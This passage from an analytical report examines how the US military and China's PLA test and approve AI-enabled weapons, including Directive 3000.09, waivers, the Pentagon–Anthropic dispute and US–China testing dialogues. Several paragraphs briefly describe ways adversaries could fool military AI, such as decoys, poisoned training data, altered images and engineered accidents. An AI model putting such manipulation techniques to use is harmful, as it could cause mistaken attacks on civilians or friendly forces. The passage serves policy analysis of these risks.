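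3. After the first operational test, they check that later changes have not damaged critical safety features, using automated tools where they can. DOT&E can order more tests if a change gives the system a new way of operating.
4. The service monitors the weapon for changes in its design or surroundings that call for further testing.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design and test plans. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman check that testers have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions. The evidence must be appropriate to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, a requirement very close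 to the idea of justified confidence.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. These systems still require testing. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the old approval no longer fits. A different AI model could plausibly be such a change, so swapping models every few months might send a weapon back to senior officials several times a year.

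The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the section on testing, so a service should still test the weapon, but the three officials no longer have to confirm that it did so properly. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board is potentially more powerful because it can waive any non-statutory requirement, including the testing section.

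The Pentagon sets no maximum failure rate in the directive. It asks designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, and points out that the only way to eliminate the risk is never to fire the weapon. A single limit would make little sense for weapons as different as a missile interceptor and a small drone, but without a limit for each weapon, officials under pressure can redefine "acceptable" after seeing the test results.

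Decision-support software is a larger gap, because the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. It covers a weapon whose software suggests targets to its operator, but a separate program that sends target lists to a headquarters may fall outside it, even if commanders approve nearly everything on the list. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the kill chain, the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would make sense for testing, because a reliable missile still hits the wrong place if the software recommends the wrong target.

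### The 90-day rewrite

Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review the policy every year after that. There is a reasonable case for both orders. Horowitz, whose old office rewrote the directive in 2023, thinks an update makes sense because the technology is changing so fast, but adds that everything depends on what the update contains. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favours an update.

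By early December there was no public sign of a new version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or completed a revision without publishing it. A delay isn't necessarily bad for testing, because three months is a short time for testers, lawyers, commanders and the armed services to agree on a careful rewrite. Until a new version takes effect, the 2023 rules remain the most detailed public statement of what the Pentagon requires.

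Outsiders can't easily tell how well the Pentagon follows its own rules. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. It is sensible to keep a weapon's weaknesses secret, but a yearly count of reviews, refusals and waivers would reveal much less to an enemy and would at least show whether the Pentagon was using the emergency exception routinely.

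### Friendly fire, bases and the Senate's bill

A week after Trump signed the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that a rushed update could endanger American troops as well as foreign civilians. He asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons and by people acting on AI recommendations. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) covered the letter as officials hurried to meet the 90-day deadline.

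Gallego also makes an argument that someone who cares only about relative advantage should accept. US forces depend on bases and airspace in allied countries. If an autonomous weapon killed people there, the host government might restrict American access, so a rival could try to trick the weapon into causing such an accident. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk and whether it had briefed allies about the weapons on their territory. A system that usually performs well can still leave its owner weaker if one mistake leads to the loss of an air base. Average failure rates are a poor guide to this danger if an enemy can choose when the mistake happens.

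The Senate Armed Services Committee had finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill two days before Gallego's letter. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. It also wanted to write the 2023 review process and criteria for testing into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system. The Pentagon would record how systems selected their targets and maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a bill from the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

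Putting the review into law would make the same rules much harder to set aside, because the Barrier Removal Board can waive a Pentagon directive but not a statute. The repository could also supply some of the evidence that measures of speed and usage leave out, especially if units can report near misses without fear of punishment. But a committee draft has no legal force until both chambers pass it and the president signs it, and negotiators can remove provisions before then.

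The draft would also make DOT&E responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work as expected against an adaptive enemy. The office had already lost about half its civilian posts after Hegseth's 2025 order, which he justified as removing redundant work. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon then proposed cutting DOT&E's funding by two-thirds in its 2027 budget request. DOT&E would need people who understood machine learning to judge the test results, and others to observe the tests in the field, even if the law required the testing.

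### Who decides when a model is reliable enough?

In early 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised a question that neither the directive nor the January strategy had settled. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of its models in lethal autonomous weapons, arguing that today's models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a person. It also wanted a limit on domestic surveillance, which has little to do with testing.

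The Pentagon wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes" and would not let a supplier decide which military uses were acceptable. Hegseth had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. He believed that commanders and the civilians who oversee them are responsible for the use of a weapon, and that a company shouldn't be able to withdraw a tool during an operation. When Anthropic kept its limits, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and turned to other companies.

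Anthropic has seen how its models behave during training and across millions of ordinary uses, so it may know about faults that a military test would miss. But it cannot judge a whole weapon without knowing the sensors, the rules of engagement and the enemy's decoys. The Pentagon can test all of these together, and Directive 3000.09 already requires it to. Anthropic's interest in its reputation and the Pentagon's interest in fielding the weapon could also affect their judgement.

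A ban in a contract is a crude safeguard because it stops a use whatever the tests show, but it doesn't depend on how well the customer tests. The Pentagon's claim to be the proper judge would be strongest if it had a well-staffed independent test office, so the cuts to DOT&E weaken that claim. Allowing "any lawful use" doesn't settle whether a system is reliable enough, since a weapon can be legal to use in general and still fail too often for a particular mission.

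Trump sided with the Pentagon in a June memorandum, which requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This also helps with testing, because the military's test results would no longer describe the model in use if a company changed it without telling anyone. Nguyen thinks the memorandum settles who controls a fielded system but leaves open whether the company, the president's lawyers, the courts or Congress sets the limits on its use. The parties may also have been arguing about different weapons, since Tan describes continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means.

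Two courts have ruled differently on two designations of Anthropic. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. These decisions concern speech and security, so even a final ruling might not establish whether any model is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon.

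### What the Pentagon has done so far

Many of the 2026 orders concern plans and procedures, some of which have appeared. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that new guidance took effect on 8 September. Hegseth also began creating the Autonomous Warfare Command. According to an internal memo that Vincent obtained, he can delegate existing powers to the command if Congress does not pass the necessary laws.

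No public list of the Barrier Removal Board's waivers seems to exist, and no published case shows it cancelling a test of an AI weapon. The board may have spent its meetings on slow security approvals and contract forms, which could have sped up fielding without reducing the test evidence. Or it may have waived tests in secret. The order that created the board shows that Hegseth was willing to let it waive tests, but doesn't prove that it has done so.

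For a report published on 14 October, GAO surveyed officials responsible for 10 weapons and tools that use AI for tasks such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. Six of them had identified risks in using their systems in operations, NPR reports. Four told GAO that their projects' requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which include verification and real-time monitoring. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

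Finding risks is partly a good sign, since a team that reported none might not have looked. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps to follow the principles. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because monitoring is the main way to catch faults that tests miss or that updates introduce. But GAO looked at only ten of more than 300 projects. Even if it had chosen them at random, finding a problem in three of the ten would be consistent with anything from about 7 to 65 per cent of all projects having it.

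In 2023 the Pentagon authorised 10 positions for its Responsible AI Division, the office that should help with such problems, and by February 2026 it had filled three. By April it had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its own plan for responsible AI, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other priorities had taken precedence, including guidance on generative AI.

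These delays began before the January strategy and, in part, before Hegseth took office, so the 2026 orders cannot have caused all of them. Ordinary shortages of staff and attention explain them at least as well as competition with another country does. The orders could still make the consequences worse, because the same few people now have more systems to advise on and less time for each. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to deal with the staffing problem and give the council a formal charter, but it had carried out neither by 22 October. GAO reports that the Pentagon is unlikely to fill the empty posts.

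Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Oliverio that responsible AI should mean the same thing as AI that works in operations. If officials accepted this, they could measure reliability under the January strategy without giving up its aim. CDAO could add error rates and the share of results that people have checked to the monthly reports on speed. Commanders would then see which systems had arrived quickly and which of those had evidence of reliability.

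## China's military: catching up while doubting the technology

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) also measures itself against one main rival, the United States, but it is trying to catch up while the Pentagon is trying to stay ahead. Chinese leaders hope AI will help the PLA catch up, but Chinese officers and engineers have published long lists of reasons to distrust the technology. If those doubts slow the fielding of AI, that would show that a military can pursue a relative advantage and still wait for evidence. Outsiders know the PLA mainly through its publications and procurement requests, so they can judge its intentions better than its conduct.

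### Winning by breaking the opponent's system

Chinese planners divide modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation gives the PLA modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, informatisation connects them through networks, and "intelligentisation" adds AI. Intelligentised warfare is fighting in which AI helps to find targets, make decisions and control uncrewed weapons. In 2017, Xi Jinping, China's leader, told the PLA to speed up intelligentisation. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reports that the PLA has not released official guidance on how it would fight this way and deliberately keeps the term vague.

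The PLA has a clearer idea of how it would win a war. Its theorists see a modern military as a "system of systems", in which sensors, networks, command posts and weapons depend on one another. In "system destruction warfare", the PLA would strike the most important connections to paralyse the enemy's whole system. RAND's *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* traces this thinking through hundreds of articles, dozens of officers' textbooks, military doctrine and official white papers, so this concept has much stronger backing than most Chinese writing on AI. A related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, uses AI to find weak points in the enemy's system.

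Suppose hitting a ship takes five steps: a satellite finds the ship, software identifies it, a network carries the data, a commander decides, and a missile hits. If each step works 90 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the chain works 59 per cent of the time. If an enemy jams the network so that it works only 30 per cent of the time, the chain's success rate falls to 20 per cent, even though the satellite and the missile work as well as before.

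A military that thinks this way can gain a large advantage, close to overmatch, by damaging its opponent's chain, even if its own never becomes more reliable. But the PLA's own attack also depends on a chain of steps, and every piece of unreliable AI weakens that chain. Some Chinese authors Bresnick studied conclude that manufacturers should test each part rigorously before connecting it to the others, and the PLA should then test the combined system.

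Chinese writers also want faster decisions. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* quotes a PLA Daily article in which scholars from two military institutions describe decision-making speeding up as it moves from "carbon-based" to "silicon-based". Chai Shan, who writes on air power, expects AI systems to manage groups of uncrewed aircraft, according to The Washington Times (2026). The US Air Force think tank that translated Chai's text said it had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy", which makes it good evidence of approved thinking, but not of a decision to buy such aircraft.

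Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, called intelligentisation a "rare opportunity" to "overtake [competitors] on the curve", as a slower car might pass another on a bend. The opportunity ends once the leading country adopts the technology too, so a country that is behind has a reason to hurry.

In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard cuts corners on safety if it is hostile and close enough to win, but not if it is far behind. Most of the experts in Bresnick's study thought the United States was ahead. Some researchers at Tsinghua University called Chinese military AI "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement. These judgments are too imprecise to show whether China is far behind or close enough to win.

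### What Chinese researchers distrust

Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and found that 59 discussed barriers to developing or fielding it. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, defence-industry engineers and researchers 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other parts of the government. The articles show what specialists could argue about in front of their colleagues, but they don't have the authority of doctrine or orders.

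Many of these worries concern data. China has not fought a war in over four decades, and its exercises are smaller and less intense than real combat. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data exists only on paper. Even data from a battle would be hard to label, because confusion and enemy deception can leave people unsure what a sensor detected. A model trained on too little data may fail in war even if it worked in exercises.

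Other authors worry that officers cannot see why a model recommends something, and one article warns against using such models in nuclear command or early warning. An enemy could also contaminate the training data, use decoys, or alter images so that software misreads them. Several authors fear that these weaknesses could lead to attacks on civilians or friendly forces, or start a war by accident.

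Chinese writers on military AI openly acknowledge that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every possible scenario, that trials are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that the PLA lacks common standards for them. Some propose standard datasets for testing AI-guided missiles and dedicated sites for testing uncrewed equipment. Like Horowitz, many see reliability as part of military strength, because soldiers will misuse or ignore a system they cannot trust. They still generally favour building these weapons, which they consider the PLA's best chance of beating a strong opponent.

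Bresnick's method may make the authors he studied look more worried than they were. He counted recommendations as signs of present shortcomings, because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. This is reasonable, but an engineer who calls for better sensors may simply want funding for them. Six of his seven pairs of search terms combined AI or machine learning with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, so he was likely to find people who write about the risk of war. This may help explain why his findings differ from those of RAND researchers, whose work Annahar's *The rise of algorithmic war* summarises. They noted an absence of Chinese discussion of nuclear escalation and uncontrolled autonomous weapons.

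Censorship could have distorted the sample in the other direction by removing the sharpest criticism. Nearly all the articles also predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they say little about the language models the PLA has since tried to buy.

### "The commander decides"

The doubts have continued in more prominent places. In January 2025, PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), an article on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities comparable to a human's. The article argued that technological gaps between countries make it very likely that someone will use immature AGI weapons in battle, "bringing enormous risks". This argument from inside the PLA is almost the same as the claim that competition leads countries to field unverified AI.

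Both men belong to China's National Defense University, which trains the most senior commanders, and Hu, a former major general, designed the PLA's first large computer war game. Their article therefore deserves more weight than an ordinary opinion column. But they phrased much of it as questions and named no Chinese weapon, and the article prompted no visible series of others on losing control of AI. They also urged readers to "boldly embrace" AGI while remaining cautious.

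PLA Daily usually proposes a human commander as the safeguard. Another article that winter said commanders should make the final decision, to protect against errors from AI's "black-box nature", according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Wang Ronghui, a scholar previously associated with a PLA engineering academy, argues that people have the initiative and creativity needed to win (Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026)).

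Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, measured how often the newspaper prints this message by running a keyword search on more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number of articles in which a human commander has final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Over the same years, the number of articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share with this message grew only from about 5 to 6 per cent. Most of the increase therefore comes from the newspaper writing more about AI.

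A rule that a commander must decide also sets no standard for testing. It could slow the delegation of decisions to machines while leaving the PLA free to field untested software that advises the commander. It might make less testing seem acceptable, because officials can point to the commander as the safeguard. But an officer with two minutes to approve a target list may be unable to catch its mistakes.

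In June 2026 PLA Daily warned about models that alter facts to suit their users' biases, according to Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. A commander is poorly placed to catch such errors because they match what he already believes. Separately, an engineer at the Chengdu institute that designs fighter aircraft has warned that language models can invent an aircraft's speed, weapons or radar range, according to *China's J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat*, on the commercial aviation blog MiGFlug.

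In April 2026, PLA Daily also urged the PLA to integrate AI faster and described AI-driven warfare as being at a "turning point", citing the US-Israeli campaign against Iran (Liu (2026)). This is some of the clearest evidence that an American advance increased the pressure in China to field AI. But it was a newspaper commentary, not an order, and no public source connects it to a shortened test.

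### New testing rules and six-month contracts

Xi signed new regulations on testing military equipment in February 2022. Their 56 articles cover the tasks, contents and management of testing, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order on military equipment assessment* (2022). Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a military think tank in Beijing, told Chan of the South China Morning Post that the main purpose was to give the PLA the final decision, "because they are the weapon consumers". The regulations should make it harder for a manufacturer to approve its own weapon, but they don't by themselves make the testers independent of officers who want the weapon quickly. Congress created DOT&E to provide that independence.

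Analysts in Global Times' *New regulations to provide PLA with rapid, combat-oriented equipment deliveries* said that procurement regulations that took effect a few months earlier were meant to bring in the most needed weapons faster. So Xi, like Trump in his June 2026 memorandum, ordered both speed and proper testing. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is public, but official announcements describe the Chinese rules only in outline, and it is unclear how testers apply them to AI.

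Yang, He and colleagues, at a research institute in Xi'an, studied a century of American testing reforms for lessons China could use. They praised the US system's organisation, unified resources and clear plans.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) collects more than 9,000 unclassified PLA procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 that involved AI. The PLA published them to attract bids from companies, so it had a reason to describe its needs accurately. It asked for software to find submarines and ships, track satellites, combine data from different sensors and recommend decisions. Many requests targeted American strengths, especially at sea and in space, which suggests that the PLA is buying AI partly to catch up.

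Most of the budgets were small, and many contracts gave companies only three to six months to deliver. Hegseth's strategy also sets a six-month target for a first demonstration. Probasco and colleagues think many of the requests were for experiments or prototypes, for which such deadlines are less alarming than they would be for a finished weapon. They found no requests for a major weapons system. Many requests required companies to have operated for at least three years, a cautious rule that keeps out some start-ups.

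A few requests set demanding absolute standards. Some specified recognition cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million. By the earlier formula for repeated trials, testers would need about 30 million error-free trials to support that figure at 95 per cent confidence. Another request, for software to detect deepfakes, included three benchmark datasets, so the PLA was buying some test material along with the product. Probasco and colleagues have no information on how well any of the systems performed.

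### Commercial language models in the PLA

The PLA is also using language models developed outside the military. Chinese researchers adapted Llama, a downloadable model from the American company Meta, into a military tool called ChatBIT. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that ChatBIT appeared to do well in demonstrations of intelligence work and mission support and outperformed comparable models. Such demonstrations are closer to developmental tests than operational ones.

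PLA units have since requested systems built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These models save the PLA the cost of training its own and let it benefit from improvements in civilian AI. But general models are trained mostly on civilian text, and the shortage of combat data that worried Chinese researchers also means testers have few realistic examples to check them against.

By April 2026 the PLA had reportedly deployed an AI agent to advise battalion commanders. The news report *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone* describes its use in a simulated amphibious assault. If the report is right, AI advice has reached units that would direct fighting on the ground. But "deployed" could mean anything from one trial unit to regular service, and success in a simulation depends on how realistically the simulated enemy behaves. FPRI's *AI Dependence and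 Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) warns that the PLA's simulations lack the chaos of real combat, so commanders who rely on them could struggle against unexpected tactics.

### Opposing "absolute military advantage"

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (December 2021) calls on countries to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" through AI. It also asks governments to avoid the "premature use" of technologies that could have serious consequences and to ensure that people can suspend a weapon at any time. As a statement of government policy, the paper has more authority than a journal article, but it tells other countries how China thinks states should behave and does not give instructions to PLA testers.

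"Absolute" advantage here seems to mean an overwhelming one, so the diplomats opposed something like overmatch rather than every attempt to get ahead. They also defended each country's right to develop advanced weapons. China can therefore try to overtake the United States without contradicting the paper, as long as it doesn't seek an overwhelming lead. Paralysing an opponent's entire military system is much harder to reconcile with the paper.

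China took part of this position to the United Nations in a July 2022 working paper on lethal autonomous weapons, which called for an effective framework to govern military AI (People's Republic of China, 2022). In a November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (China's State Council Information Office, 2025), the government accuses "a certain country", plainly the United States, of seeking "absolute strategic superiority", and promises that China will not join an AI arms race. It wants to keep weapons under human control and stresses the need for "a quality control system", but it does not explain how much testing that system would require.

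The white paper also cites "global military revolution trends" as one basis for China's development of military AI. Following such trends is partly a response to what other militaries do, whether or not China calls this a race.

In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang (2026) expects China to take a more active part in controlling new military technologies. He writes that Chinese strategists worry about how these technologies interact and the security risks this creates. The concern is plausible, since it also appears in articles Chinese specialists wrote for one another.

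Others read the official position mainly as diplomacy. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, thinks China wants to shape new security rules and calls its embrace of transparency selective. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) connects the white paper to a Chinese tradition that puts military modernisation and secrecy ahead of reassuring rivals. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) points out that the 2021 policy leaves China free to build autonomous weapons.

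A rule against overwhelming advantage would restrict the leading country first, so it suits China to propose one while it thinks it is behind. The rule may still be a good idea, and China's concern about premature use may still be sincere. China could make its position more credible without giving up much by publishing its testing rules for AI weapons. These would show how it judges evidence without revealing any weapon's faults.

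### Central control and honest reporting

The Communist Party's control over the PLA could slow the adoption of AI. Officers used to waiting for orders may make little use of software meant to help them decide for themselves. Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that centralised decision-making may limit how much the PLA gains from such software. Politics would then delay fielding even if the technology worked, so the delay would not be evidence of better testing.

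Political control could also speed up adoption. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Xi has made this need more pressing. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Only two of the commission's seven seats remain filled, one of them by Xi. Lim attributes both the purges and the turn to AI to Xi's distrust of his commanders. This is an inference about Xi's motives, but if it is right, the PLA has a domestic reason to field AI that would exist even without an American lead.

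Purges may also damage the evidence that testers need. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to hide bad news, and disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results". Suppose a system fails in 100 of 1,000 trials, but units report only 20 of those failures and record the others as successes. Testers would calculate a failure rate of 2 per cent instead of 10 per cent, and be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 3 per cent. More trials with the same false reporting would make them more confident in the wrong answer.

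Lim expects false reporting to have the worst effects on software that learns from reports on readiness, supplies and personnel. A model that finds submarines from sonar recordings doesn't depend on an officer's account of his unit. But people still run its trials and write up the results, so false reporting could hide its failures too.

PLA Daily often discusses flawed data. Lim counted about 340 articles that link AI to the quality or management of data, including warnings about models that score highly in evaluations but perform poorly in use. Yet he found none that connected political pressure on officers to the data that military AI would learn from. The newspaper's writers may not have seen the connection, or they may have known that they could not publish it. Either way, their technical warnings are not evidence that the PLA is dealing with the effect of political pressure on its data.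 New regulations on military theory, in force since March 2026, also cover what the PLA's writers publish and how (Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*), so the doubts they publish may become a less reliable guide to what they think privately.

Chinese military writers have expressed caution about AI extensively and for years, so it is probably not just a performance for foreigners. But it may have little effect on fielding. No public record shows the PLA delaying an AI weapon because it failed a test, or shortening a test because of something the United States did. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces. Repeated procurement notices for the same product might reveal which prototypes failed, but the notices that Probasco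 and colleagues studied are no longer online.

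## Proposals for rivals to share testing standards

A country can do little to influence how carefully its rival tests, other than talk to it. Danzig, whose CNAS report warned that the pursuit of superiority leads to accidents, also argued that the United States must help its opponents keep control of their own technologies. He wanted agreed reporting systems, shared controls and common plans for accidents. American and Chinese experts have since jointly drawn up lists of good testing practices, and in 2026 the two governments began to discuss exchanging some of their methods. No public agreement between them covers the testing of AI weapons.

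### From glossaries to joint tests

Rivals could share anything from definitions, which would carry almost no risk, to a test of a real weapon with foreign observers present. The table lists the options, starting with the least revealing.

| What the rivals share | Risk it could reduce | Secret it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Each side misreads the other's promises | Almost none |
| Descriptions of review procedures | Each side assumes the other skips tests, and hurries to keep up | How long reviews take and who can waive them |
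| Test methods | A military tests badly and fields a faulty system in good faith | The decoys and jamming its testers expect |
| Minimum requirements | Officials lower the standard under pressure | Roughly how well each side's systems perform |
| Incident data | The same fault causes a second accident, or an accident looks like an attack | Faults that an enemy could trigger on purpose |
| Test results | A rival fears a system that its owner controls well | The conditions in which a weapon fails |
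| Observed or joint tests | Neither side believes the other's reported results | Sensors, tactics and performance |

Even agreeing on terms is difficult. China's 2022 paper for the United Nations listed several features of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, including that nobody can stop them once they start. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can stop it. If both countries promised to test their autonomous weapons thoroughly, the promise could cover different weapons in each country.

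Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have met since 2019 to discuss AI and national security, and each team has developed its own list of definitions (Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*). *Preventing Blind Trust* (Modern Diplomacy, 2025) reports that they had not finalised a shared glossary by October 2025. The Chinese experts were working out what "meaningful human control" requires, while the Americans did not use the term. The two lists are still useful because a negotiator can look up what the other side means.

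In a 2021 paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre suggest that countries publish how they test military AI without revealing what any weapon can do. The United States already takes this approach to legal reviews of weapons, promoting the practice while keeping the reviews private. Publishing test procedures could ease the fear that drives a "race to the bottom" on safety.

The United States would reveal little by sharing more of its testing standards, because Directive 3000.09 is already public. China has published its own rules only in outline, so Washington would probably learn more than Beijing from an exchange. But the directive only describes what officials should do, and a reader in Beijing can't tell from it how often Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board waives it.

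Test methods and minimum requirements are more useful and somewhat riskier to share. CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI* recommends starting with definitions and transparency, then working together on civilian problems such as verifying self-driving vehicles, and later holding discussions between militaries. This order lets engineers learn to work together before anyone has to discuss weapons.

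A minimum requirement could be a number, such as a maximum failure rate, or a rule, such as retesting after every update. Rules seem likely to last longer, because a limit set for today's image recognisers may be of little use for whatever replaces them. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), stresses how hard it is to predict AI's effects on warfare.

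Sharing incident data could expose weaknesses to a rival. If a navy reported that its drone boats steer towards bright reflections, an enemy could build a cheap decoy. The navy could avoid this by fixing the fault before reporting it, as software companies often do with security flaws. That delay makes sense if only the navy's own boats have the fault, but not if the rival uses the same commercial software and needs the warning now.

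Sharing full test results seems unrealistic for now, since the Pentagon is unlikely to give Beijing what it withholds from the American public.

### What the talks have produced

CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) is the most detailed result so far. It lists 22 practices that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on after nearly two years of unofficial talks. The experts want testers to work in conditions as close as possible to real use, show that their simulations are sound, and keep testing throughout a system's life. Test plans should identify possible catastrophic errors, especially in strategic command and control. Before a military moves a system to a new setting, it should look for new hazards.

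In several of the 22 practices, the experts ask governments to publish parts of their testing procedures, exchange lessons and consider standards for investigating serious incidents. They also suggest that governments consider which practices could become part of a binding agreement.

The list doesn't set acceptable failure rates or bind any government, so a military could follow most of it and still field a system that fails too often. It is valuable as evidence that Chinese and American specialists can agree on what good testing looks like. That agreement is consistent with the worries Chinese engineers have expressed in their own journals. Horowitz and Scharre make a fair case for such talks, arguing that participants risk little because they don't speak for their governments, and that some of them may later join government.

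In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on what the White House calls "super intelligence" (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue would cover testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In prepared remarks quoted by ChinaTechNews.com (2026), he said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before the models are released.

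Bessent was speaking of advanced models in general, not weapons, but the exchange could still affect military AI because the Pentagon and the PLA both use commercial models. A shared method for measuring how often a language model invents facts would help both militaries, though it wouldn't test how the model behaves when an enemy feeds it false reports.

The two governments may not go much further soon. Their dialogue has no means of verification or enforcement (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails in September, and in November he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Accusations of AI theft are another obstacle (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert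 system for AI safety*, 2026), because a government that thinks the other side steals its models will be slow to explain how it tests them.

### When a safer weapon is also a better one

Nearly everyone who proposes sharing testing standards admits that if testing makes weapons work, helping a rival test also helps it fight. Imbrie and Kania (2019), in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, warn that cooperation could let competitors deploy military AI "more quickly and effectively". Horowitz and Scharre think a government has to judge whether an adversary is more dangerous with effective AI or with unsafe AI.

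RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that a test of how well a model carries out cyberattacks can also help train a model to carry them out, since a developer can keep adjusting the model until its score rises. Safety research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs. RAND therefore prefers that the two countries share risk management procedures and experience with incident reporting. The United States might learn from China about incident reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

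Chinese researchers will probably discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND agrees, but argues that even a lead of a few months could matter. This argument is stronger for a new training method than for advice on how to organise a test range, since any competent military can work that out from public documents.

Safety measures can also encourage greater risk-taking. According to RAND, American officials declined to give Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons, partly because they feared that better control would lead Pakistan to keep the weapons at higher readiness. The same could happen with AI. If 10 systems each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, their owner should expect 0.1 accidents a year. If better testing halves that chance and the owner responds by fielding 30 systems, the expected number rises to 0.15.

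Whether to share testing standards with a rival depends on how often the rival's mistakes would hurt others in peacetime and how likely war is. Suppose a rival's armed patrol drones meet another country's ships 2,000 times a year and fire by mistake once in 10,000 encounters. The chance of at least one mistaken attack in a year is 18 per cent. If better testing made the mistake ten times rarer, the chance would fall to 2 per cent, but the drones would do more damage in a war.

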